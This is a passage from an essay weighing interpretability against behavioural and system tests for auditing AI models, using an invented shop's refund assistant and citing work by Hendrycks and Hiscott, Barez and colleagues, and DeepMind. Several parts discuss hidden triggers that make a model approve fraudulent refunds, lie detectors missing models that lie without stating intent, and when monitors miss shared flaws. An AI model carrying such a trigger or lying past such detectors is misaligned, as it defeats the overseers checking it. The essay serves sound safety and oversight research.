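| The check misses every flaw the test misses, and the false alarms overlap completely | 400 | 8,100 | 4.7% |
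| The check misses every flaw the test misses, but the false alarms are independent | 400 | 7,695 | 4.9% |
| The check catches every flaw the test misses, and the false alarms are independent | 0 | 7,695 | 0% |

If the errors are independent, the internal check removes half of the flawed models that passed the test. If the check misses every flawed model that the test misses, it removes none. It still removes some sound models, so flawed ones make up a slightly larger share of the models that remain. The shop should then be slightly less confident after the second clean result, although it would probably feel more confident. In the best case, the check catches all the remaining flawed models, which is possible because it catches half of all flawed models and the test misses only 40 per cent.

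The internal check catches half of the flawed models in every row, so its success rate alone is a poor guide to how much it adds. Researchers could measure the overlap between the two checks by planting flaws in many models, running both checks on each model, and counting the flaws that only the internal check finds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but this measurement would be better than assuming the checks are independent.

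Internal and system-level checks are likely to miss some of the same flaws when they use the same prompts. If none of those prompts triggers a flaw, neither the activations nor the replies are likely to reveal it.

A second check also produces more false alarms. If the two checks' errors are independent, 14.5 per cent of sound models fail at least one check, compared with 5 per cent for the test alone. Someone has to investigate each of those models.

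These figures don't cover faults outside the model. Suppose the refund assistant's loop and payment tool have a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, independent of any flaw in the model. The chance that the assistant has a flaw in the model or a serious fault outside it is 9.2 per cent after a clean behavioural test and 7.4 per cent after two clean results with independent errors. Even a perfect internal check couldn't reduce that chance below 5 per cent.

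### Networks that may have no short explanation

Researchers may also be looking for explanations that don't exist, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

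Some researchers compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. Keeping only a model's main features makes an explanation shorter but leaves out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

Many newer models add to the difficulty by using a "mixture of experts", in which a layer has many small MLP blocks, sometimes 256 or more, and uses only a few for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one activation can change which experts the later layers select. Researchers then struggle to separate the effect of the patch from that of the different experts.

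However, a procedure can have a short explanation even if the model that contains it doesn't. For example, one sentence can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory whose million entries nobody could condense into a paragraph. The quotation-mark circuit described earlier has only nine connections, although it came from a model trained to be sparse. To learn how its model applies a deadline, the shop similarly doesn't need an account of everything the model has learned. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because someone who knows how to use a directory still can't tell which entries contain misprints. The shop therefore still has to test unusual requests.

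Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend studying a model's internals, but through representation engineering. This approach, which Hendrycks helped to develop, uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change properties such as honesty. Probes and steering work this way, and both produce internal evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore counts against relying on complete circuits, but not against adding a probe to behavioural and system tests.

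### False confidence from partial explanations

A partial explanation can be worse than none if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of interpretability research and describe how it could arise. Researchers often study a more readable substitute for a model, such as one built from transcoders, but the original can produce the same outputs by different computations. If they find no "deception circuit" in the substitute, they may be tempted to declare the original safe, when they have learned only that they didn't find one in the substitute.

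Hendrycks and Hiscott describe findings that looked convincing at first. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components performed less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

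Barez and colleagues also note that even a correct explanation of a behaviour might not let anyone control it. If engineers at the shop disabled a circuit that approves late refunds, backup components might approve them instead, so the engineers would have to test the whole assistant again to find out whether the repair had worked.

Behavioural tests can produce false confidence too. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, internal evidence reduced a confidence that the tests alone had encouraged.

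It is a sensible precaution to give an alarm from the internal check more weight than a clean result. In the invented example with independent errors, a clean internal check lowers the chance of a flaw from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent, while an alarm raises it to 19 per cent. Testers can also follow up an alarm by writing prompts designed to expose the suspected flaw, but a clean result gives them nothing specific to try. The weight an alarm deserves still depends on how often the two checks miss the same flaws. If the internal check misses every flaw that the test misses, any alarm it raises about a model that passed the test is false.

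### Whether the effort would do more good elsewhere

Suppose the shop instead spent the money for the internal check on better behavioural tests, raising their catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent without increasing false alarms. The chance of a flaw after a clean result would then be 2.3 per cent, slightly lower than with two independent checks. Whether the same spending would improve real tests this much is an empirical question.

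Hendrycks and Hiscott say that mechanistic interpretability has had "roughly nonexistent" returns after more than a decade, and they want researchers to put fewer resources into it, though not to stop entirely. That phrase is too harsh now, since the audit of Sonnet 4.5 came a few months after they wrote.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from around the start of December 2025, gives a milder conclusion by Google DeepMind's interpretability team about its own work, and explains why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. Most existing methods struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long reasoning and agents in complex environments. The team had also been measuring its progress badly. In 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features, and it improved that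 score without learning whether the results were useful. It learned more from the comparisons with plain probes described earlier.

The team now chooses "proxy tasks", objective tests of progress towards a larger safety goal. For example, researchers might try to discover a goal that colleagues have planted in a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. According to the team's account of the audit, the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

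The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test yet miss every model that lies without stating its intention.

Barez and colleagues cite several recent works that make similar demands, including Orgad and colleagues (2026). These works call on interpretability researchers to make falsifiable, reproducible claims and to make their work more useful in evaluations and other applications. Barez and colleagues also assess methods partly by what people can do with the results, and ask whether simpler methods would do just as well.

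A 2026 reply to the DeepMind team, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this standard favours the wrong research. It argues that interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are therefore the ones that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world before they had worked them out.

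Both are reasonable objections to judging all research by its immediate uses, but they are much weaker when someone is deciding whether to rely on a particular product. Research that might become useful in ten years could deserve funding without giving the shop a reason to trust its refund assistant now.

### Explanations of parts and of the whole

The most direct objection to combining internal and system-level evidence is that explaining a system's parts may not explain the whole system. Zhu and colleagues accept that researchers need to study individual components, but describe three problems with putting the results together.

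Explanations of a system's components come in different forms. An engineer might have attention weights from the model, a map of the important pixels from an image reader and a log of actions from a tool. These have no common scale, so the engineer can't use them to tell whether the model's attention or the choice of tool contributed more to a failure.

An error can also cause a failure several steps later. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent misperceives something at one step, which limits its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a failure at the seventh step. A correct explanation of any single step could still fail to explain why the whole run failed.

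Finally, a busy system handles many requests at once. An engineer may have thousands of explanations of individual steps and still not know which request failed, or whether it failed because of a bad decision or because requests were competing for the same resources.

Zhu and colleagues use SHAP, a popular method for dividing the credit for a result among several inputs, to illustrate the mismatch. SHAP averages what each input adds to every possible combination of the others. This makes sense when inputs can partly replace one another, but the parts of an agent usually can't. Suppose the refund assistant works only when all four of its parts are present. Then 15 of the 16 possible combinations achieve nothing, and SHAP gives each part a quarter of the credit, which doesn't help the engineer decide which part to improve.

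This is a good argument against simply collecting explanations of the parts. But Zhu and colleagues offer no experiments, and engineers can partly solve all three problems. They can use the replays described earlier to compare different parts on the same scale, by checking whether correcting each one leads to the right refund. Replays from successive steps can show where the run first went wrong. Engineers can also label every log entry with its request, which separates one customer's case from another's but doesn't prevent requests from interfering with one another.

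Internal evidence can help once engineers have traced the failure to one run of the model. If the model misreads a deadline even when it has the right policy, a researcher with access to the weights can study that single decision. The system test measures the effects of the mistake, and the internal analysis may explain why the model makes it. Neither method requires a complete explanation of how the assistant works.

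Zhu and colleagues also propose judging such work by having specialists carry out realistic oversight tasks, with and without an explanation, on systems with deliberate faults. An explanation is useful if it helps the specialists predict, prevent or diagnose more failures. The DeepMind team would probably accept this standard, although its own proxy tasks are mostly about single models.

### Five claims about the refund assistant

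The shop can apply the same standard to its own claims. The table lists five that it might make about the refund assistant.

| Claim | Evidence the shop needs | What internal evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides ordinary requests correctly | A random sample of real requests, with decisions that staff have checked | A few ideas for unusual cases to test |
| The model has no hidden trigger that makes it approve fraudulent refunds | A deliberate search for triggers, using methods that have found planted ones | Possibly a trigger that nobody thought to try, but no proof that none exists |
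| The assistant never pays a customer twice | A review of the loop's code, tests with delayed confirmations, and a comparison with bank records | Nothing |
| The assistant passes difficult cases to a person | A comparison of its warnings with its actual mistakes on new requests | Possibly a better warning than its stated confidence |
| The shop can explain any wrong refund | Complete records of each run, and replays with corrected inputs | An account of how the model used its inputs, if the fault lies there |

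Internal evidence is most useful for finding hidden triggers. If a trigger appears in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 requests has only a 3 per cent chance of including it, so more random testing would be an inefficient way to find it. The shop could ask the developer whether its internal checks find planted triggers that ordinary prompts miss. If those checks find nothing in the shop's model, the shop should say only that this kind of search found no trigger. It can also limit the damage from an unknown trigger by having the loop block any payment larger than the original order.

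The shop can be much more certain about double payments, even though internal evidence is irrelevant to them. If the loop attaches the same reference number to both attempts, the payment provider can recognise and reject the second. An engineer can confirm this by delaying the provider's reply and checking how much money moves.

For difficult cases, the shop can measure how much internal evidence adds. Suppose the assistant makes a mistake on 50 of every 1,000 requests, and staff have time to check 100. If they check the requests on which the assistant reports the least confidence, they catch 20 mistakes. If they also use a probe's score to choose, they catch 30. The shop can then compare the benefit of catching ten more mistakes per 1,000 requests with the probe's cost. It should repeat the measurement whenever engineers change the prompt's layout, because a new layout weakened the steering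 direction in the web-agent study.

The promise to explain every wrong refund is the hardest to keep. Replays can show whether the error came from the retriever, the loop or the model, and an engineer can usually find out why the retriever or the loop failed. If the model misreads the deadline even with the right policy in its input, only an analysis of its internals could explain why, and that analysis might fail. A shop that uses the model through its developer's interface can't attempt this analysis, so it could honestly promise to find the step that went wrong, but not always to explain the error.
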